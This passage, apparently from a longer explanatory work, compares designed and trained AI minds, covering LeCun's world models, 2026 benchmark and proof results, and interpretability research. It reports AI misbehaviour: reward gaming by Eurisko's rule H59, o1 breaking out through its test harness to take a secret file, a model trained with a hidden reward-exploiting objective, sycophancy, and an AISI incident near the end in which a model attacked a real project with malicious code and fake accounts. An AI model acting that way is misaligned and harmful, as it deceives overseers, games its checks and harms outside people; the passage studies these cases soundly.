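The world model has to cope with a world that nobody can predict in detail. LeCun's solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA:

1. An encoder, which is a trained network, turns the current observation into a list of numbers, called its representation.
2. It does the same for the next observation.
3. Another network, the predictor, takes the first representation and the action, and predicts the second representation.
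4. Gradient descent adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual representations.

Training also changes the encoder, so it can learn to leave out whatever the predictor can't predict. For example, a video might show a ball that moves one step to the right each second and a leaf that flickers at random between −1 and +1. If the representation includes the leaf, the best prediction for it is 0, which always gives a squared error of 1. The error can fall to zero if the representation includes only the ball.

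The error is also zero if the encoder outputs the same numbers for every video. Researchers call this collapse, and preventing it is the main technical difficulty. A recent method adds a penalty unless the representations, taken together, spread out in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that, under certain conditions, this method recovers the variables that govern a simulated world, and each can be computed as a weighted sum of the values in the representation. Few trained networks have such a guarantee. The exact version holds only if the variables are Gaussian, and many that matter to a robot, such as whether a door is open or shut, are not. The guarantee weakens gradually as a world departs from the conditions.

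A hierarchy of these models can plan further ahead. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each level has its own representation and takes steps twice as long as the level below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and the first state it predicts becomes the target for the next level down. This repeats until the lowest level chooses the robot's movements. With a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the system succeeded 18% of the time with one level, 39% with two, 73% with three and 63% with four. As LeCun had hoped, the higher levels retained the robot's location but lost the position of its legs.

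The method doesn't always work well. Using three levels worked badly when the robot had to push a T-shaped block, probably because the recorded episodes were too short to provide enough training data. The higher levels also learned to drop details only where some things changed much faster than others, which was not true of the object-handling tasks. With recordings from real robots, the team tested the quality of the plans without having a robot carry them out.

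Researchers at Meta and the Canadian institute Mila trained larger models of this kind, with up to 8 billion parameters, on recordings from 12 types of robot. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, found that the prediction error follows a scaling law:

L = A × C^(α − γ ln C) + E

C is the computation used in training, E is the error that no amount of computation removes, and the other constants come from fitting the results. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after picking something up, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. So LeCun's architecture appears to benefit from scaling much as language models do. His main disagreement with the laboratories is about what a network should learn to predict.

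### Whether built-in objectives would make it safe

LeCun also thinks his machine would be safer than a language model. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but there may always be some unusual prompt that gets around the training. His machine would check every plan against its cost module before acting, and it couldn't rewrite the module's intrinsic cost. His company, AMI Labs, promises "controllable and safe" systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails".

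Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, replied in 2023 that the plan has an unsolved alignment problem. He accepted that it might lead to a kind and controllable machine, but only if somebody can write an intrinsic cost that produces kindness, which is a hard technical problem. The 2022 paper suggests motivating empathy by assigning a low cost to perceiving joy in nearby people. A machine that plans well might find that drugging people, or showing itself pictures of happy faces, lowers the cost more reliably than helping anyone.

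Adding a penalty for harm helps only if someone sets its weight correctly. Suppose the machine scores each plan by adding 1 point per minute to 1,000 times the chance of injuring someone, then picks the plan with the lowest score. A five-minute plan with a 0.1% chance of injury scores 6 and a safe eight-minute plan scores 8, so the machine picks the dangerous one. If the multiplier is 10,000, the dangerous plan scores 15 and the machine picks the safe one. A rule that forbids any plan above a certain risk avoids this trade-off, but both the penalty and the rule rely on the world model to estimate the risk, and the world model is a trained network whose contents nobody wrote. If it learned to ignore the detail that makes a plan dangerous, that detail would never reach the cost module.

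Like Lenat's fix for Eurisko, the unchangeable cost function in LeCun's design stops the machine from tampering with its objective but doesn't make the objective a good one. Still, the design has an advantage over language models, which have no separate part that contains the objective. In LeCun's design, people would know where the objective is and could test it separately.

### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to develop these ideas at a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs. He is its executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun runs it. In March 2026 the company announced it had raised $1.03 billion. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that in early June it still had no product and only about a dozen staff. In September Michael Rabbat, a co-founder, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss products, according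 to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

AMI's scientists publish their research. H-JEPA came partly from the company, and French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) also credits it with RoboJEPA, although the RoboJEPA paper names only Meta, Mila and Canadian university groups. One of the paper's senior authors, Mahmoud Assran, has since joined AMI. In late October LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted another study. According to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026), it shows a small model forming a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. A better picture should help a machine plan but is not enough on its own, and the company's strongest planning results so far come from simulated mazes and blocks. After less than a year, that is no reason to dismiss the approach.

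### Marcus, Goertzel and Chollet

Marcus continued to argue for combining neural networks with symbols. In his 2022 article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he argued that networks are good at rough pattern recognition but unreliable where mistakes matter, while symbolic programs can apply a single rule to every case. His criticism is a practical version of Fodor and Pylyshyn's.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) is a good example of what he recommends. A symbolic engine derives everything it can from a geometry problem. If that doesn't produce a proof, a language model suggests an extra point or line to draw, and the engine tries again. The engine solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems alone and 25 with the language model. But in 2025 models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by reasoning in ordinary language, without a symbolic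 engine.

Marcus wrote that year that OpenAI's o3 had accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI, because it solves problems by writing and running conventional programs. He has a point, since a Python interpreter is as symbolic as anything in Cyc, but the interpreter contains no knowledge of the problem. The network determines when to use it and writes the program, so o3 supports the case for giving networks symbolic tools much more than the case for building in rules or facts.

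In 2022 Marcus also offered Elon Musk a bet that by the end of 2029 no AI would be able to do three of the following: follow a film, answer questions about a novel reliably, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and translate any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. With three years left, models already translate many of their own proofs into such a form, but cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen looks much further off.

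Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", thinks language models can be part of a general intelligence but not its centre. In OpenCog Hyperon, which he and colleagues described in 2023, the centre is the Atomspace, a large store of linked facts, goals and programs. The programs are written in a special language, MeTTa, and can rewrite one another. Logical reasoning, evolutionary search, neural networks and a system for directing attention all work on the same store, so when one cannot make progress, another may help. Goertzel calls this "cognitive synergy".

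The reasoning part attaches probabilities to statements. To find out how likely an A is to be a C, it can go through B:

P(C given A) = P(B given A) × P(C given B) + P(not B given A) × P(C given not B)

Suppose that 80% of a company's engineers cycle to work, 90% of all its cyclists own a helmet, 20% of all staff cycle and 30% of all staff own a helmet. Cyclists with helmets make up 18% of the staff. The other 12% of staff who own helmets don't cycle, and they make up 15% of the non-cyclists. The estimated share of engineers who own a helmet is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 75%. Anyone can check this calculation, but it assumes that being an engineer makes no difference to helmet ownership once you know whether someone cycles. A neural network might have learned from data that it does make a difference.

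Goertzel expects Hyperon's parts to help one another, whereas Clune feared that separately invented parts would interfere. An early version of Hyperon came out in 2024, but it produced none of the record results of 2026, so there is still little evidence that its parts help one another.

In 2019 François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. By this definition, a program that has practised a task millions of times may be very skilful without being very intelligent. To measure intelligence in this sense, he created ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-3 solved none of them.

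Chollet thinks that networks are good at intuition, and that solving an unfamiliar problem also takes a search through possible programs. This search is difficult because there are so many programs. With 50 basic operations, such as "rotate" or "fill", there are 50⁵, or more than 300 million, programs of five steps. If a network can narrow the choice to five likely operations at each step, only 3,125 programs remain. In 2025 Chollet co-founded a company, Ndea, to develop this combination of networks and program search.

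Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had already tried a simple version in 2024. He had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This method solved about half of a public set of puzzles. Search helped a great deal, but the intuition guiding it came from a language model trained on ordinary text and code, with no new architecture.

### Sutskever's age of research

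Ilya Sutskever's doubts carried particular weight because he had been one of the strongest believers in scaling. He helped build AlexNet and was OpenAI's chief scientist before he founded Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel that AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to research, "just with big computers". Scaling had given companies a reliable way to turn money into better models, but he no longer believed that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

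His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique. He said a second student, who practised for 100 hours and did almost as well, would probably have the better career. Sutskever thought some principle of learning was missing, and said he had ideas about it that he could not discuss.

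He wants to train a mind by a better method, not design one in Goertzel's or Lenat's sense. He also expected existing methods to keep improving for some time, so the progress of 2026 does not prove him wrong, though it came faster than talk of a finished age might suggest.

### Puzzles and proofs in 2026

Chollet's tests have given the clearest record, because he designed them to be easy for people and hard for language models. He and his colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that o3 scored 3% on the second, harder set. The third set, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the way to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every game and that the leading models scored under 1%. Zvi Mowshowitz collected the results of the next generation of models in two newsletters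 that November:

| Test | Earlier score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | None | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

Models went from solving almost none of the games to solving most of them in eight months. That is strong evidence against the claim that systems built on language models can't plan or cope with new situations. It's weaker evidence about how efficiently they learn, since developers knew what kind of puzzle to expect and could train their models on similar ones.

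Practice on similar problems is a weaker explanation for the results in mathematics, because nobody had solved these problems before. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, both are sums of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. The proofs show that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Lance Fortnow, who studies such problems, called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

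In the same month, an AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and may have been the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis states that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, which limits how far the number of primes can differ from a simple formula.

LeCun told MIT Technology Review in January 2026 that language models can't truly reason. By the end of November, that no longer reasonably described the systems that laboratories build from them. He could still say that these systems are not pure language models. In his conversation with Manyika, he distinguished a pure model from one that produces many answers and has another network choose the best, which he called a very primitive form of search. Limiting the claim to pure models makes it defensible but much less important, since the laboratories don't plan to rely on pure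 text prediction.

### What the results owe to scale, training and tools

Marcus and the laboratories can each find support in these proofs. Scott Aaronson noted that both proofs of VP ≠ VNP have versions for Lean, a proof checker. Lean is a symbolic program that people designed and understand, and it accepts a step only if the step follows from written rules. People can therefore accept a 200-page argument that passes the check without having to trust the unfamiliar kind of mind that produced it.

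But checking a proof is different from finding it. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. Finding the ideas evidently did not require an elaborate designed system around the model. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error that a proof checker would have caught.

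Checkers may have mattered more during training, when they supplied automatic rewards. The strongest results have come in mathematics and code, where these rewards are easiest to provide. If size alone were responsible, subjects without such rewards should have progressed as much. But size also matters, because a small model would hardly ever find a step towards proving VP ≠ VNP for reinforcement learning to reward. Outsiders can't measure the two contributions separately, because they would need to train the same model without one or the other.

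The puzzle scores suggest that the designed setup around a model can also make a considerable difference. With the same weights, GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost 30 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 in the adapted setup than in the other. Human knowledge also contributed to the results. In October, OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. The experts who accepted it, Michael Douglas, David Gross and colleagues, said it had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on.

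So the results favour training, although the systems relied on more than scale. People designed the checkers, rewards and tools, and left the mathematical reasoning to the network. None of the winning systems had a separate module for beliefs, causes or goals, a design the critics thought indispensable.

### The Atlantic's engineering disaster

In July 2026 a public dispute began over whether the whole approach was bad engineering. *Generative AI Is an Engineering Disaster* (The Atlantic, 2026) argued that language models "might be the worst technology ever deployed" by economic and engineering measures. Technology companies may be buying 70% of the world's high-end computer memory, prices for ordinary buyers have risen sharply, and each added parameter improves a model less than the last. The article contrasted this with the older practice of writing human habits of thought into code, which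 needed far less data and computing power. It quoted Sutskever as saying that companies prefer brute force "because it gives you a very low-risk way of investing your resources".

The article is right about diminishing returns, which Kaplan's formulas imply and Altman openly describes. Its main technical complaint is weaker. It says that good software scales logarithmically, while the computation a language model needs grows with the square of the number of words. No program that reads all its input can scale logarithmically, since reading twice as many words takes at least twice as many steps. The squared growth comes from the part of a transformer that compares each token with every other, so 1,000 tokens make a million pairs and 2,000 make four million. It applies to the length of one text, not to the number of users. Designers can also limit it, as the Olmo 3 team did by restricting most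 layers to a fixed window of tokens.

The article also leaves out how quickly a given level of ability becomes cheaper. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. Total spending has risen because companies keep buying more ability.

The article offers a better example, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's "tiny recursive model", which won a $50,000 prize. The network has about 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises its own answer. It scored about 45% on the first ARC test and 8% on the second, where o3 scored 3%. These results are remarkable for a network of its size and show how much a good design can save. But the network can only solve ARC puzzles, and because it learned to do so through training, its success doesn't support a return to written rules. An expensive method might also still lead to general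 intelligence, so the dispute over waste doesn't settle the older question of whether to design minds or grow them.

### Robots and learning from little data

The critics' case is strongest where machines have to deal with the physical world. In a lecture quoted by Fortune (2026), LeCun said that systems which manipulate language are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". O'Brien's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes a growing number of researchers who have left language models for world models because robots learn so little from text. One of them, Fei-Fei Li, founded the company World Labs to build models that learn the structure of space and time, including how objects respond to force.

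A shortage of data is a large part of the problem. People had written trillions of words before anyone trained a language model, but nobody had kept a comparable record of how people use their hands. Zholus and colleagues combined 23 public collections into 6,692 hours of robot activity, or about nine months. Their real robot arm practised grasping, lifting and moving objects, which toddlers do easily. World models may be the better way to learn such skills, but so far they have mostly done so in simulations and simple laboratory tasks. Their makers also train them by gradient descent, the same method used for language models.

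People also learn language from far less data than models do. By a common estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while the larger Olmo 3 model was trained on about 55,000 times as many tokens. Once trained, a model can infer the rule of an ARC puzzle from a few examples, so the inefficiency is mostly in the original training. This inefficiency matters a great deal when examples are scarce or a mistake breaks something, but little when text is plentiful. If Sutskever or anyone else finds his missing principle, the first sign would be models that need less data to train.

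## Whether a designed mind would be easier to understand, 2022 to 2026

By late 2026 trained networks outperformed every designed system at mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles. These results did not show whether anyone could understand such a network well enough to trust it. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued in 2025 that nobody could, and this was one reason they expected superintelligent AI built by present methods to be a disaster. Other researchers doubted that a designed mind of the same ability would be easier to understand.

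### Grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI in their book as "grown, not crafted". In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares explained that when a model tries to escape from a test environment, nobody can search its code for a line that sets "escape lab" to true and change it to false. As Gyges also said, people understand the training procedure but not what comes out of it.

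He gave two examples. When ChatGPT began flattering users too much, OpenAI instructed it to stop, which he said largely failed. When Elon Musk found his company's chatbot Grok too "woke", the company retrained it a little and it started calling itself "MechaHitler". MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* links the Grok episode to an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. It concludes that developers can patch particular faults by trial and error but have little insight into their causes.

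The laboratories accept most of this description. Amodei has repeated a remark by his co-founder Chris Olah that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard said that a gardener can water and weed a tomato plant without knowing how it works. But the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the British Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem. Neel Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind team that studies the inside of networks, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false, and one of the firm's partners later admitted that it was.

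Soares exaggerates how helpless developers are. OpenAI also replaced the flattering version of ChatGPT with an earlier one within days. It said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. So developers can sometimes trace a fault to the data or the reward, much as a programmer traces one to a line of code. But they usually can't identify the part of the network responsible, or be sure that retraining has removed the fault and not just hidden it.

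### The same mistake in four lines and in eight billion numbers

In 2024 people noticed that leading chatbots thought 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. A short program can make the same mistake:

```
def bigger(a, b):
    x = [int(part) for part in a.split(".")]
    y = [int(part) for part in b.split(".")]
    return a if x > y else b
```

The program splits each number at the decimal point and compares the pieces, so 9.9 becomes 9 and 9, while 9.11 becomes 9 and 11. Since 11 is more than 9, it returns 9.11. This method works for ordering Bible verses or software versions, but not decimals. Changing the test in the last line to `float(a) > float(b)` fixes the error, and anyone who reads the program can see what the change will do.

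Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, has about eight billion parameters and 458,752 neurons in its main processing layers. Yudkowsky and Soares describe in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, one of the online supplements to their book, how researchers at an independent laboratory called Transluce found the mistake there:

1. They recorded which pieces of text made each neuron most active.
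2. They trained another AI model to summarise each record in English.
3. They asked Llama which number was bigger and looked up the neurons that were most active, especially on the word "bigger". Many of the summaries mentioned dates, the September 11 attacks or Bible verses.
4. They suppressed the neurons for dates and Bible verses, and Llama gave the right answer.

Yudkowsky applauded when he saw the demonstration, because he had never seen anyone correct a language model's reasoning from the inside. But he and Soares point out that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. They add that knowing what kind of text activates a neuron is much less than knowing everything the neuron does, whereas Deep Blue's engineers could have explained every number in their chess program. Suppressing the neurons for Bible verses might also have made Llama worse at finding them, and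 this could not be ruled out from the summaries alone.

Larger models are even harder to understand. *A Full Description of an LLM*, another of the supplements, uses Llama 3.1 405B as its example of a grown system. Reading the model's 405 billion parameters at one per second, without stopping, would take almost 13,000 years.

However, the four-line program can only compare two numbers. Much of the contrast is between a small program and a large one, so it doesn't show how readable a designed program would be if it could do everything Llama can.

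### Labels and meanings

The safety researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that designed systems are harder to understand than people think. His post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, discusses a well-known Bayesian network about a pavement. The season affects whether it rains and whether someone turns on a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. If every node is a yes-or-no question, the network needs only 11 probabilities: one for the season, two each for rain, sprinkler and slipperiness, and four for wetness.

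A probabilistic model with labelled variables looks easy to understand, but Wentworth thought this was because of the labels. Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain, and the pavement is wet 90% of the time when it rains and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The chance of a wet pavement is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34%. Renaming "rain" to "exercise" or "X2" doesn't change the answer. If the sensor that supplies the value for "rain" also reacts to street-cleaning lorries, the label is wrong, but the calculation doesn't show it.

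People who want to know what a labelled node stands for have to compare it with the world, just as they would with a neuron. Wentworth called the labels "suggestively-named LISP tokens", borrowing Yudkowsky's old complaint about symbolic AI. He suggested that people were lucky to have unlabelled networks, because nobody could wrongly believe they understood such a network.

Zachary Lipton had raised a related doubt in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which questions the common belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so anyone can read the weight for "vaccinated" in a model that predicts flu. But the weight can be positive or negative depending on what else the model includes. These invented figures show how:

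| Age group | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 900 people, 20% catch flu | 100 people, 30% catch flu |
| Under 65 | 100 people, 5% catch flu | 900 people, 8% catch flu |
| Everyone | 18.5% catch flu | 10.2% catch flu |

Vaccination helps both groups, but a model without people's ages would give it a positive weight, as if it caused flu. A reader could easily misunderstand this weight, even though it is correctly labeled and its value is visible.

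Steven Byrnes, who had also criticised LeCun's plan, agreed with Wentworth's main point but thought his title went too far. He granted that a probabilistic program with 5 unlabelled parameters would be easier to understand than a neural network that needed 5,000 for the same task, but argued that nobody would understand either if the numbers were a trillion and a quadrillion. He expected any probabilistic program with general intelligence to have billions of unlabelled nodes learned from data.

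Wentworth also slightly underrates labels. An engineer who connects a rain gauge to a node has a good reason to call that node "rain", because the engineer knows where its value comes from. This advantage disappears once the program creates its own nodes, as a general intelligence would have to do for nearly everything it learned.

### Complexity that comes from the world

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made a broader argument in 2023, in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*. It goes roughly like this:

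1. The general intelligence we know of, in animals, comes from huge numbers of simple connected units, and machines made the same way have overtaken the alternatives.
2. Among systems of this kind, networks that run as matrix calculations are the easiest to study. A researcher can read every number in them and repeat every run exactly, which nobody can do with a brain.
3. A model that predicts all kinds of human writing has to represent the world that people write about. Any other model that did this as well as GPT-4 would therefore be about as complicated.
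4. So a much more readable alternative probably doesn't exist, and looking for one distracts people from studying the networks they have.

1a3orn compared people who call networks inscrutable to an astronomer in 1600 who looks at Tycho Brahe's enormous tables of planetary positions and gives up, though Johannes Kepler went on to find his laws of planetary motion in those tables.

Cyc is good evidence for the third step. Anyone could read one of its 30 million rules, but its own staff gave up trying to keep the whole collection consistent. Labels help someone who already knows which part to examine, but even if every node in a billion-node Bayesian network had a correct one-paragraph explanation, a person reading one a minute would need about 1,900 years to read them all.

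But the world can't be the only source of complexity, because networks also find complicated solutions to simple problems. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 is 7. A programmer can write this in one line, but the network had more than 200,000 parameters and used trigonometry. It represented each number as an angle on several circles at once. To add two numbers a and b, it combined their angles with the standard formula for cos(x + y), then gave each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), where w depends on the circle. The score is highest when c is the correct sum.

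Networks also store more concepts than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second concept is present, the neurons have the values −0.5 and 0.87. Multiplying these values by the matching numbers in each direction and adding the results gives −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Setting the negative results to zero leaves 0, 1, 0, so the network can recover the right concept as long as the three rarely occur together. But neither neuron stands for a single concept, which makes the network harder to understand than its subject matter requires.

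1a3orn is probably right that nobody will find a simple model of everything people write about, but that doesn't mean every such model must be as hard to understand as the ones gradient descent produces.

### Separate parts, and what Eurisko did with them

Several people replied to 1a3orn that designers could at least keep a machine's goals separate from its knowledge. The knowledge would be enormous, because it would include details such as tyres usually being black but not looking black when muddy. The goals matter more for safety and might be small enough to check. A language model mixes the two in the same weights. LeCun's plan and Yudkowsky's 2001 design both separate them.

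1a3orn supported such designs but expected limits on how modular an intelligent machine could be. One limit appears in LeCun's design, where the cost module's goals are readable but depend on a world model that nobody can read.

Lenat's discovery program Eurisko gives evidence for both sides. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* in 1983 that changes to a large block of code almost always broke it. He therefore split each rule into dozens of small labelled slots, such as one for when the rule might apply and another for the new concepts it should define. Because the program had information about what belonged in each slot, it could then make sensible changes to its own rules almost every time.

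Lenat designed the program Eurisko, but its behavior was not predictable. He used it to design fleets for a war game. In the game, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

Eurisko itself, not a programmer, created the rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries, called H59 in Lenat's paper. Its high score excited Lenat and his colleagues, but at first they couldn't understand what made it so good. They worked it out only by monitoring the rule closely as it ran. Eurisko also created a rule that all machine-created rules were terrible and should be deleted, which was one of the first rules it deleted.

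Any designed mind that learns will create most of its own contents, so H59 is a better guide to how one might behave than a program written entirely by people. A readable program can still exploit a badly chosen score. According to MIRI, OpenAI's o1 did something similar in 2024 during a hacking test. The server it was supposed to break into failed to start, so it got into the software running the test and used that software to get the secret file. In H59's case, though, Lenat's team could find the exact rule responsible and say how it worked, which nobody can do with a language model except in simple cases.

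### Whether intelligence can be understood in principle

Even if Wentworth and 1a3orn are right about every existing kind of system, they could be wrong about what people could build with a better theory. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the answer to whether intelligence is understandable in principle is "Probably." Yudkowsky and Soares give four reasons in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*.

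They begin by noting that people who called something beyond explanation have often been mistaken. Scientists once believed that life needed a vital force, and Lord Kelvin still thought so in 1903. Chemistry proved them wrong. But no short theory of the cell replaced the vital force, and biologists have had to study thousands of proteins largely one by one. This history suggests that people will eventually explain intelligence, though perhaps only as a mass of details and after a century or more.

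Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that intelligence shows regularities. Bees build hives but not dams, whereas humans went from chipping handaxes to building nuclear reactors with little change in their genes. If every task needed its own mental machinery, that range of abilities would be an incredible coincidence. The argument is good, but the regularity could be in how brains learn. Someone could then fully understand the learning method without understanding what a particular brain had learned, as with neural networks.

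The evidence from human psychology is weaker. A mother can predict her child's behaviour better than any formal model of the brain can, and some people with amnesia repeat a joke word for word whenever a nurse comes in. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that there is a level of explanation between neurons and everyday talk about wants and beliefs. They are probably right, because the joke stays the same even when the situation differs slightly. But the mother makes her predictions with a brain as complicated as her child's, and she can't write down how she does it. Her success shows that behaviour has patterns, but those patterns may not be simple.

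Their main reason is that researchers already understand some parts of intelligence, such as what makes an explanation simple. In Ray Solomonoff's theory, a hypothesis that takes n binary digits to write as a program starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose someone sees 1,000 coin tosses that alternate between heads and tails. A program for "repeat heads, tails" might take 100 digits. "A witch did it" sounds simpler, but it predicts the tosses only if the program also lists them, which takes another 1,000 digits. The first explanation therefore starts with a weight at least 2⁹⁰⁰ times greater.

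Solomonoff's method offers insight into reasoning, but no computer can carry it out in full. Shane Legg proved in 2006 that a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself. For any program that predicts the next digit of a sequence, he showed how to construct a sequence that always does the opposite of what the program predicts, yet is hardly more complex than the program. The world isn't designed to defeat a predictor, so a fairly simple program might still learn it well, and Legg's proof doesn't rule out a short theory of human-level intelligence.

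Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a language model may have no short, complete description, because the machinery behind one behaviour might occur in a thousand places. They compare this to a burning log. Nobody can predict which ember will fly off first, but people understand fire well enough to use it. Together, their reasons make it likely that people can understand intelligence in this general way. But they don't show that anyone could do so soon, or that a machine built from that understanding would have thoughts people could follow.

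### What interpretability had achieved by 2026

Interpretability researchers try to work out the steps a trained network takes to reach its answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that an explanation should match those steps as well as the answers. For example, a program can add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time or calculate 100 × 101 ÷ 2. Both methods give 5,050, but it would be wrong to explain the program's answer by the formula if it had added the numbers one at a time.

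Ayonrinde and Jaburi also identify an assumption behind the whole field, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It holds that if a network succeeds on new cases, people can understand the methods it learned. They call this a conjecture and argue that the project can't succeed without it. People who hope to design a mind rely on much the same unproven assumption.

In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published an experiment that measured the possible trade-offs of making a language model easier to understand. They trained models with nearly all the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron was connected to only a few others. Then, for each of several simple tasks, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping it able to do the task. The part that remained was on average about 16 times smaller than the part left in an ordinary network with the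 same prediction error.

One task was to close a piece of text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse network, one neuron detected quotation marks and another distinguished single ones from double ones. A later layer copied this information to the end of the text. People could follow the whole process, almost as if someone had designed it.

But these networks needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability. At that rate, the larger Olmo 3 model would have cost between $275 million and $2.75 billion to train instead of $2.75 million, which helps explain why no company sells such a network. The experiment supports the view that training can produce more readable networks if designers restrict their structure.

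Other work has tried to find faults in ordinary networks. In 2025 Anthropic gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting 52 supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The access evidently helped, but the teams knew there was something to find, and the training data included documents describing the flaws, which real investigators would be lucky to have.

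Yudkowsky and Soares make a rough guess that the field is between one fiftieth and one five-thousandth of the way to the understanding people need. Some specialists have also lowered their aims. In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and towards methods that help with particular safety problems. Researchers can now explain many small pieces of a model's behaviour and sometimes change them, but nobody can examine a leading model and certify that it has no dangerous goals.

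### How trained systems behaved in 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked a real software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The institute then replayed the scenario, as it reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. But when the institute asked about such attacks separately, the model often said they would be harmful. Soares had described the same gap between what models say and what they do in a 2025 conversation with Clearer Thinking. He said that chatbots say someone with symptoms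 of psychosis should get some sleep, but in a real conversation they may tell the person that he is the chosen one.

The people running the test contributed to the incident by leaving internet access on and turning off the safeguards against hacking. The same model could not have reached a stranger's project from a sealed test environment. A designed agent with the same internet access and a badly chosen goal might also have attacked the project.

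The gap between what the model said and what it did is more informative about training. Developers reward a model for judging conduct well and for completing tasks, but nothing in its architecture forces its actions to follow its judgment. A machine like LeCun's would at least have a separate objective that investigators could examine. But newer Claude models attacked less often, so this fault is not a fixed consequence of training.

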